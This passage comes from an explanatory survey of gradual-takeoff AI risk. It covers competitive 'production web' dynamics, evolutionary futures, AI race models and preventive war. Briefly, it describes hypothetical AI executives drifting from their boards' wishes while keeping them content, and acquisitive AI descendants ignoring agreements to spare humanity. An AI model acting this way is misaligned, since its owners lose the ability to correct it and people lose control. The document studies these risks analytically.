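If growth is proportional to saving, *c* is about 0.04 in Christiano's example, and the saver keeps 69% of its share. But a firm that grows 10% more slowly than the economy keeps 40%, and one that grows half as fast keeps 1%. So the argument works if looking after people slows growth by a few per cent, but fails if it halves it.

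Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about delay. In his account, an AI chief executive starts out meeting its board regularly so the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and its competitors have stopped holding them. The AI warns the directors that its decisions will suit them less well without the meetings, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. The boards face the same collective action problem as the two hasty firms, though they skip meetings instead of tests. Antitrust law also makes it awkward for them to agree to stop skipping them.

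Critch called this a failure of bargaining between companies, since each AI did what its board told it to. Christiano called it a plain failure of alignment. In his view, an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they want is a textbook case of what alignment researchers try to prevent.

Part of this is a quarrel over words. Christiano was using "aligned" to mean that a system is really trying to do what its owner wants, while Critch meant a matter of degree, and he thought small shortfalls could add up. If each of a million decisions preserves 99.99% of what people care about, practically nothing is left at the end. (This assumes that the losses multiply and nobody makes them good. Critch doubted that a nearly aligned system would correct itself.)

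But the dispute rests on a factual disagreement about how much checking a good AI needs. If a small team can fix the AI in a couple of days, it was already nearly aligned, and a company that skips the check saves very little. If the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, companies will be tempted to skip it, but the system was badly aligned. Critch's argument requires checks that take little enough effort for the AI to count as nearly aligned, but enough time for a company to lose its market by doing them. That is possible in a business where deals take seconds, but he did not estimate how much time or effort the checks would take.

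### Could AI make the bargain?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought AIs might be able to solve even a bargaining failure. If each company has a loyal AI, the companies can ask their AIs to design a way to cooperate. The AIs would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. She called this plausible and said it needed more research.

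It is a good reply to the claim that loyal AIs must stay trapped in a race that all their owners hate. But the AIs have to make the deal while the boards still have the power to insist on it. They also can't help with the race to build them. Shulman agreed with Kosoy that capable and loyal AI could work on cooperation by itself, but thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing it.

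Critch suspected that AIs would be much better at striking some bargains than others. Companies can easily agree to produce more, but a goal like good relationships between parents and children is hard to write into a contract. The parts of each society that care only about production might then cooperate so well that they overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked how this would work if, for example, the United States and China both made widgets. He argued that an American firm that shared its methods freely with Chinese firms would lose money, and competition would weed it out. A firm that sold its methods for as much as it could get would be doing what the United States would want. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this part of his case remains a conjecture because he never gave an example in which such deals leave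 their host countries worse off.

Shulman doubted that governments would let competition push people out of control. A handful of them control most of the world's wealth and weapons, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats far smaller than the end of humanity. Honest AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. He thought these governments were few enough to reach a deal, and that they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them, and that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

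Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other out of control and into extinction this century at 10% or more. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving, by 2024, a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction. Both figures are personal judgments that aren't based on a model.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. Critch agreed with a reader who said that the production web requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that the story stops being plausible if people largely fix either one. He and Christiano still disagreed about whether a new researcher's time was better spent on alignment or coordination. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want products that do as they are told. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story had tried to build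 such products and failed.

Christiano showed that competition alone doesn't separate owners from their property. But most people own few shares or none, and an AI that serves its shareholders perfectly may do nothing for anyone else. People with few or no shares would have to rely on governments like the ones Shulman had in mind. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those governments would need them less every year.

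## The view that unchecked competition leads to a future nobody chose

Competition among firms, tribes, states or AI systems can drive the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Guive Assadi calls such an outcome an *evolutionary future* in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*

Under this definition, a future is evolutionary if it differs in a large and lasting way from what the most powerful actors would have done if they could have decided together before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unhappy doesn't count, because the actors could have agreed to it. Nor does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. Assadi also leaves out extinction, although many extinction risks come from collective action problems. His definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad, so people could like a future that nobody chose.

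### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, even though farming produced more food, because the extra food went to feeding more people. Suppose a valley could feed 100 foragers well or 1,000 farmers badly. The farmers would have ten times as many fighters, which would matter more in a war than how well each of them ate. A band that preferred foraging could therefore continue only until farmers wanted its valley.

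The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A family could decide to plant a field, but Stone Age people had no way to decide what the whole species would do.

He presents this history as a plausible reading of the evidence, and it may be incomplete. It is also a mixed example of harm, because farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible. A forager who could have vetoed farming to protect her grandchildren's health would have prevented those too.

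### Two ways competition could fix the outcome

Most people no longer farm, because the industrial revolution changed which ways of life were advantageous. But if technology eventually stops advancing, whichever way of life is dominant at that point could remain so indefinitely, since no new invention would displace it.

Competition could also change what the competitors want. Even if it later ended and everyone could choose, they would choose according to values that competition had already altered. Assadi's example is a population of *digital minds* (minds that run on computers) whose owners could copy the most productive ones and edit the rest. After many rounds of this, the minds might concentrate better and care more about their work. They might enjoy their jobs more, or be more afraid of doing them badly. If both kinds worked equally well, competition wouldn't favour the happier kind.

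This could happen quickly. Suppose one mind in a million has a trait that lets it leave 1% more copies per generation than the others. The trait will take about 1,400 generations to reach half the population. That is about 35,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in humans, but less than four years if it lasts a day.

In his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explored where such a process might end. A digital mind could hand parts of its thinking to specialised software, much as people hand arithmetic to calculators, which presumably feel nothing when they multiply. If software can also plan and negotiate without feeling anything, and does so more cheaply, minds that do these things consciously will lose work to minds that use the software. Eventually there could be a busy, inventive economy in which nobody experiences anything.

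This depends on consciousness being a competitive disadvantage. Nobody knows whether the best planners have to be conscious, but if they do, competition will preserve consciousness. Even minds that stay conscious might have to give up friendship, art and hobbies, because time spent on them earns nothing. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent outcomes like these.

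### Is the present an exception?

Modern life doesn't look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and their rivals don't overrun them as a result. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this freedom is temporary and calls the present the "dream time". For most of history, population grew until most people had little more than they needed to survive. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, and people have spent some of the surplus on things that don't help them compete. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising. Further population growth could then bring it back to subsistence.

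Digital minds could use up the surplus much sooner, because they would not need twenty years to grow up. Suppose one costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10. Every owner can then gain $9 an hour by running another copy, so they keep making copies until there are so many that an hour's work earns only about $1.

Assadi gives another reason why competition may seem weaker now than it will later. Technology is changing so fast that selection has little time to weed out the institutions that suit it badly. Similarly, the complaint that generals always fight the last war is fair only if wars change quickly. If technology slowed down, selection could catch up, which suggests that among ordinary human institutions, an evolutionary future is more of a danger after a takeoff than during it. This reasoning doesn't apply to digital minds, which could go through hundreds of generations between one invention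 and the next.

Rising living standards are weaker evidence against Hanson's view than they seem. An economy must grow a great deal before it can build replacements for its workers, and workers benefit from that growth while it depends on their labor. Chickens also did well at first, as farmers fed and sheltered them and their numbers grew enormously long before anyone built a factory farm.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

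Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give its citizens an edge over each other but lead somewhere nobody wants to go.
- **Strong coordination.** Independent states could agree on the same bans and enforce them together.
- **Strong defence.** If defence were much easier than attack, a society could ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

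Whether anyone can bring these conditions about is a separate question. But if competition is bound to win when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no odds. Suppose each of the three conditions has a 30% chance of being met if the earlier ones are not. The probability that none is met is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. This table shows how the result changes with the odds.

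| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones fail | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 1% |

Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to be quite confident about at least one of the conditions. This is Assadi's main conclusion. He does not claim that an evolutionary future is likely.

These conditions are a minimum because they only make it possible to choose the future. A world government might still choose badly or fall apart. Even one that lasted a million years before breaking up into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

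There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent an evolutionary future, but something still might. If there is an even chance of avoiding it even when all three conditions fail, 34% becomes 17%. He also notes that humanity might go extinct or lose control to AI first. If the chance of that is 20%, the original 34% falls to 27%.

The conditions also affect each other. Weapons that make conquest easy make a world government more likely, while weapons that make it hard protect small societies. So if nobody has conquered the world, that is some evidence that defence is strong. If this evidence raises the chance of the third condition from 30% to 60%, the lower bound falls from 34% to 20%.

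### A race across space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled what unchecked competition could look like in the distant future. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his model could also apply to humanity's descendants.

In the model, colonists launch "seeds" toward "oases", which are places with usable resources, such as stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. The new colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Colonies want different things, and some may prefer to stay put and enjoy what they have. But in *The Great Filter*, Hanson observes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered. After enough generations, the only colonists at the front of the wave of colonization are those whose behavior keeps them there.

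Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and colonists must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey on average. Each colony then delivers *N*/*A* seeds to the next oases. At the very front of the wave, where every oasis is still empty, Hanson finds that

*N*/*A* = 1

If each colony at the front founded two new ones, some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until colonies at the front launched as early as they could while still replacing themselves. If only one seed in a thousand survives, each colony would then launch a thousand seeds to found one new colony, and the other 999 would be lost.

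Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but still have their ancestors' preferences use what they can to try to catch up with the front, rather than settling down.

Property rights could prevent much of this waste, but the colonists would have trouble enforcing them. In an email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson explained that the colonization front already moves as fast as anyone can sustain. The resources needed to catch a cheat who gets ahead of it therefore grow roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead.

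Hanson's model needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, points out that his colonists travel short distances at a time, which gives selection many chances to act. Its own model has long journeys and few generations. A wave that crosses ten billion light-years goes through a billion generations if each hop is ten light-years, but only ten generations if each hop is a billion light-years. Hanson also assumed that technology had stopped changing, and he left coordination between colonies for later work.

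### Patient competitors

In 2012, Shulman challenged the idea that competitors must give up their other values to keep pace. Assadi knows of no earlier version of this argument.

Settlers who want to fill the universe with happy lives could expand as ruthlessly as rivals who only want to expand, and put off creating those lives until there is nowhere left to claim. Their probes would carry instructions for what to do afterwards. The probes need a huge store of information anyway, so Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow them by only one part in a trillion. By the time the rivals had travelled ten billion light-years, these settlers would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

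The race has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. If it went on forever, even this handicap would eventually decide the outcome. The settlers could also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would make their values far less likely to mutate than genes.

Hanson accepted that patient settlers could do this, though he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The settlers would also need to be able to defend what they had claimed. If that took a lot of resources, they might have to keep building weapons forever and never get to the happy lives. Somebody would also have to give the probes these instructions, and it might be simpler to build probes that only expand.

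Shulman's argument is strong for values that can be satisfied later, since a probe can postpone happiness for ten billion years. It is much weaker for people who are already alive, because they can't postpone eating for a month. Rivals that don't need food or clean air, like the firms in Critch's production web, have an advantage that people can't overcome by being patient.

### Could it happen within decades?

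Some people fear that even a smooth takeoff would end ordinary human life within about 10 to 80 years. In their scenario, the first powerful AI systems are fairly kind, defences prevent an early disaster, and everyone even agrees to leave Earth alone.

At first there is plenty for everyone in the rest of the solar system. AI systems that claim more of it can make more copies of themselves, and the copies are just as acquisitive. Eventually, hardly anything is left to claim except Earth. By then, most AI systems are descended from the ones that claimed the most, and they may not care about an agreement their distant ancestors made. Even if nobody attacks people outright, people might die out slowly, or alter themselves so much to keep up that they are hardly human any more.

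Kind AI systems would probably foresee this and try to agree on a permanent safeguard, but they would have to do so while they were still powerful enough to enforce it. If AI systems think and reproduce thousands of times faster than people, delaying for a year would be like people delaying for thousands of years.

The figure of 10 to 80 years is a guess and does not come from a model. The scenario also assumes a lot of variation for selection to act on. If AI systems could copy their values without errors, as Shulman's settlers do, kind systems could have kind descendants for a very long time.

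An AI civilisation would also give up very little by sparing Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so even a slight regard for people could be reason enough to do it. But protecting Earth would still be a collective action problem, so somebody would have to enforce an agreement to spare it.

### Is prevention worse?

A permanent safeguard would need enough power to stop any runaway population anywhere, for as long as the universe had resources worth taking, and enough judgment to let harmless new things flourish.

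Critics doubt that anyone could design a system of central control, and they think it would be no safer than competition. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have guessed that steam would one day drive mills and ships, but she could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan she made for a good future would probably have done more harm than good. People today may be in an even worse position to plan for AI. If they centralised power now, it would go to whoever was best placed to take it, and those people might be cruel or foolish.

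Assadi shares some of this concern. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no outside world to compare themselves with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning world government might decay. Hanson has pointed out that organisms, firms and legal systems all seem to deteriorate with age, and a government without rivals would face little pressure to reform.

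Hanson largely agrees with the pessimists about how competition works, but he doesn't regard the result as a catastrophe. He thinks it is normal for descendants to live and think in ways their ancestors would dislike, and he asks people who want to prevent this whether they object to all change. He also thinks preventing such change would take a dangerous concentration of power, which could block good changes as easily as bad ones. The farming case gives him some support, because foragers might well have hated the modern world, but few people living in it wish foragers had been able to prevent it.

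He is right that dislike of unfamiliar values is a poor reason to stop change. But after every past change there were still people who could enjoy their own way of life, and a world without consciousness would have no one to like the new values. Someone can object to that outcome and still welcome most other changes.

In an essay on the space frontier, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi is cautious about trying to influence the outcome because, if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will probably fail too. He thinks helping states coordinate may be more promising than promoting a world government, which could become a tyranny.

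## The view that a race makes developers careless

A race can do damage within a few years, long before selection has changed anyone's values. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to test less, even if both care about safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this to states in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warning that an American rush to human-level AI risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could cut safety to beat a rival that isn't racing, and its haste might persuade China to start.

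### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first true AI, which will be extremely powerful. Five quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team's *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
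- *µ* is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. If it is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, set by its own precautions alone, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

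Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.5. B can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, which gives it a nearly even chance of a working AI, whereas it gains nothing if A wins. So A has to cut its own safety to 0.5 to make B give up. A's score is then 1.0, which B could match only by taking no precautions, making disaster certain. A wins, as both teams expected, but its AI has an even chance of causing a disaster.

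If teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

where *Δ* is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best (*s* stays at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*). A lead of only 0.1 over a bitter rival therefore means a 90% chance of disaster.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2:

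| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous because the teams have more to gain by beating each other. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, since the best team's lead over the next is likely to be smaller. But more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if *µ* is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

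The effect of information is more surprising. People often hope that openness will calm an arms race, because rivals who can see each other's real strength have no need to assume the worst. In this model, the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capabilities. A team in that position has a fair chance of winning safely, and cutting precautions puts that chance at risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose, and two teams that know they are almost level are like A and B with a tiny gap between them. (Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if both skill and enmity matter little, but knowing nothing is never worse than either.)

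This result is about capability and doesn't extend to conduct, because each team in the model chooses its precautions only once and can't observe another team's precautions and respond. The model is therefore a reason for laboratories to think twice before publishing how far ahead they are, but not a reason to hide their accidents.

All the teams would do better if they were all careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on sharing the profits of AI, gives a formula for a team's average payoff. By that formula, two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities get about 0.29 each when *µ* is 2. They would get 0.5 each if both took every precaution.

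### Where the danger comes from

Much of the danger comes from how much better it is to win than to lose. If losing were nearly as good as winning, enmity would be close to zero, and no team would cut its precautions. Another assumption in the model is that precautions slow a team down. If they made the AI more useful instead, a team could take them and still win.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that competition and harm that falls on everyone each encourage risk-taking, and that together they can create a race to the bottom.

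*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model of firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks.) In the model, when more firms share the same resources, they devote more of them to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

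Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't build it. But if nine other firms are racing, a tenth firm that stays out can expect −20. If it joins, it has a one in ten chance of winning and can expect −19.2. This might explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

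With these invented numbers, though, the tenth firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe by even one percentage point. The argument that "someone else will build it anyway" therefore holds only for a firm that adds almost nothing to the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about what happens if one competitor is careful. In the example with teams A and B, B uses A's caution to overtake it. In the newer model, if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too. Giving each firm more resources in this model can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are many.

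### What changes in a gradual race

A gradual race has many small prizes along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. The competitors share a market in each round, and whoever completes the last round first also wins a large prize. Careless firms skip the precautions that careful firms pay for and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Customers may also find out that a firm has been careless and refuse to buy its product that round.

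In this evolutionary model, firms tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating their best move, so profitable behaviour spreads. Some firms are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then copy their rival's last move.

This table shows what a firm earns per round if carelessness makes it 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback is 60%, and customers have a 50% chance of catching a careless firm in each round. Each column is scaled so that a careful firm earns 1 against a careful rival.

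| Firm | Rival | Short race | Very long race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1 | 1 |
| Careless | Careful | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 1.8 |
| Careless | Careless | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the short race, the final prize is nearly all that matters, and the faster firm gets it, so the firms face a collective action problem. In the very long race, the final prize is too distant to matter much, and each firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does, because customers who catch a careless firm buy from the careful one.

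But a long race doesn't help much if customers can't see what firms are doing. If customers never catch careless firms, a careful firm with a careless rival earns 0.6 and could earn 0.8 by being careless too. Visibility helps in this model because customers see how a firm behaves, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals see only how capable a team is.

For short races, Han and colleagues found two thresholds. If a careless firm moves *v* times as fast as a careful one, two careful firms earn more than two careless ones when the risk of a setback is above

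1 − 1/*v*

but careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is above

1 − 1/(3*v*)

If *v* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the firms would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. This range widens as more firms join the race, because it takes only one careless firm to win.

Below 33%, selection in the model favours carelessness. In long races, firms can even become too careful. If the risk of a setback is only 10%, two careless firms would each earn 1.35 in the table's long race, yet careful behaviour still spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

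That conclusion depends on whom a setback harms. In the main version of the model, it harms only the careless firm, and Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' average earnings. A 10% chance that a product fails may be worth taking, but a 10% chance of a catastrophe for the public is much harder to justify. The model supports the idea that a gradual race can reward caution, but it is a poor guide to how much caution is needed to protect the public.

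Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) also found that rivals may be too hesitant. In its model, two firms can each release an AI system immediately or test it privately and decide later. A firm that releases first gets a bigger share of the market, but its release shows everyone whether its system is safe. If private tests are reliable, both firms may rush to release when they would earn more in total by waiting. If the tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk.

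Two firms are more likely to rush to release their AI systems if the systems are similar. If one turns out to be safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waited will have lost customers for nothing. Each firm may also release early only because it expects the other to.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe and prevent any further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, and being able to withdraw such systems is one advantage of gradual change. The assumption would be much less reasonable for a system that has copied itself elsewhere or a model that anyone can download.

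### People in an imitation race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each in the role of a technology company. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last.

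The winner received a prize of 100 units, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would lose everything in a setback. For a player who chose unsafely in every round, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that participants would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally like risk would act less safely. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group.

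Participants seemed to respond to their rivals instead. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe in the next round. Participants who started unsafe also tended to stay unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being behind was associated with fewer unsafe choices, according to the estimate.

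The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Everyone in the study also had a rival, so it can't show whether people are more careless in a race than they would be alone, which is the main question. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Role-play exercises can include more of the politics. The best-known may be Intelligence Rising, the subject of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The British charity that took over the game in 2024 uses such exercises to explore possible futures and raise awareness of AI risks. These aims probably influence the scenarios, so a game that ends in disaster is weak evidence about what real developers would do. The game is mainly useful for showing players decisions they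 hadn't thought about.

### Why aircraft makers are careful

Aviation is highly competitive, yet flying is very safe. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

In 2020, the researcher Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry about its adoption of AI and found what he called a gentle race to the top, according to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*. Airlines' very thin profit margins give them good reason to want cheap automation. But the industry was starting with uses such as planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Firms also invested in testing without being told to.

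One reason is that a crash is very bad for business. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing paid large fines, lost contracts and suffered lasting damage to its reputation. A crash can also put people off flying with any airline, which gives competitors a shared interest in safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. The phrase "race to the top" therefore doesn't quite fit the industry, which discourages firms from competing over who is safest.

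Aviation firms have been cautious about AI partly because of the market, but also because regulators can keep an unsafe product from flying. Writing in Fortune (2020), Hunt described an attempt by NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, to have AI report when a plane has cleared the runway. The usual approach to certifying aircraft requires engineers to consider every possible input and output, which is often impossible with AI. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus knew that new rules were coming, and most firms didn't want to invest heavily in something those rules might forbid.

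Even these pressures sometimes fail. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) points out that Boeing knowingly withheld information about a design flaw from regulators before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The center, which campaigns for AI regulation, uses the case to argue that companies can easily put profit ahead of safety. The crashes do show that fear of losing customers isn't always enough to keep a company careful, even in an industry where customers care a great deal about safety and failures are impossible to hide.

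AI developers face weaker pressure of this kind. A bank that buys an AI system will notice if the system loses its money, but may not notice or care if the same system helps a stranger attack a hospital. Anyone who works in aviation can also report problems anonymously, without being punished for what they reveal, and safety scientists search the data for signs of trouble before an accident. The industry has had more than a century and many hard lessons to develop such habits, while even a gradual AI takeoff may allow only a few years.

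## The view that shifting power between states leads to war

States usually go to war on purpose. Scholars have long thought that war is most likely when power is shifting from one state to another, because the state losing power may prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position. AI could cause such a shift, and a gradual takeoff would spread it over years.

### Why rational states fight

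In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it but would lose 10 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so each can expect 40 from war. Both would be better off with any split that gives each more than 40.

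If A became strong enough to win 80% of the time, it could expect 70 from war and B could expect 10. Both would then prefer any split that gave A between 70 and 90 to war. An unequal balance of power changes which deals are possible, but it doesn't explain why states would fight instead of making a deal. The lack of a world government doesn't explain it either, since it leaves states free to negotiate as well as to fight.

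Fearon thinks rational leaders can still fail to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to war, because they have private information about their own forces and gain by bluffing. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Russia therefore saw no need for real concessions. Japan couldn't simply correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

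Leaders may also face a *commitment problem*, which arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. This can cause a war even if both sides agree about who would win. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it has no fear of a later invasion.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) points out that even when two sides seem to have no possible compromise, as in a dispute over a throne or a holy city, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so these disputes are also commitment problems.

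### A sudden shift and a slow one

Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make war rational for the declining side. Take two states, Rising and Declining, that share benefits worth 100 a year, and make these assumptions:

- Each has an even chance of winning a war today. Rising's chance will increase to 80% and then stay there, and both states know this.
- The winner of a war gets all the benefits from then on, but the war permanently destroys 10% of them.
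- Each state values next year's benefits 10% less than this year's.
- Neither state can bind itself to future terms.

Suppose the whole shift happens within a year. If Declining fights now, it can expect 45 a year, half of the remaining 90. If it waits, Rising will be able to expect 72 a year from a war and won't accept less, leaving Declining at most 28. Rising could offer Declining the entire 100 in the first year to keep the peace. Declining would then get 55 more than from fighting in that year, but at least 17 less in every later year. The later losses outweigh the gain, so Declining fights. Both would do better if they split everything equally forever, but Rising would break that agreement as soon as it was strong.

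Now suppose Rising's chance of winning goes up by three percentage points a year for ten years. Rising can keep the peace by giving Declining 69 in the first year, slightly less each year until it gives 45 in the tenth, and 18 every year after that. Declining never does worse than it would by fighting, and Rising always does better. Rising gives most of the compensation while it is still weak enough to have a reason to.

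If states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for a sudden shift to cause war is

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *Δ* is the shift in the odds and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. The 30-point jump meets it, since 0.27 is more than 0.1, while a three-point step gives only 0.027.

A series of small steps can also lead to war, because Declining can see the later steps coming. Colin Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. If Rising gained three points a *month* for ten months, no single step would meet Powell's condition, but Declining would still fight because there would be too little time to compensate it. This table shows how long a steady shift from 50% to 80% must take for peace to be possible.

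| Benefits that war destroys | Next year counts 10% less | Next year counts 5% less |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 20% | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 25% | Any length | Any length |

States that care more about the future need a slower shift, because a permanent loss matters more to them. If war destroys 10% of the benefits, a four-year takeoff is slow enough in one column and too fast in the other. (This assumes that power shifts steadily over the whole four years.)

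Gradual change therefore weakens this cause of war, but it gives other causes more time to start one. If misjudgement carries a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk is 2% for a one-year transition and about 18% for a ten-year transition.

### How often declining states attack

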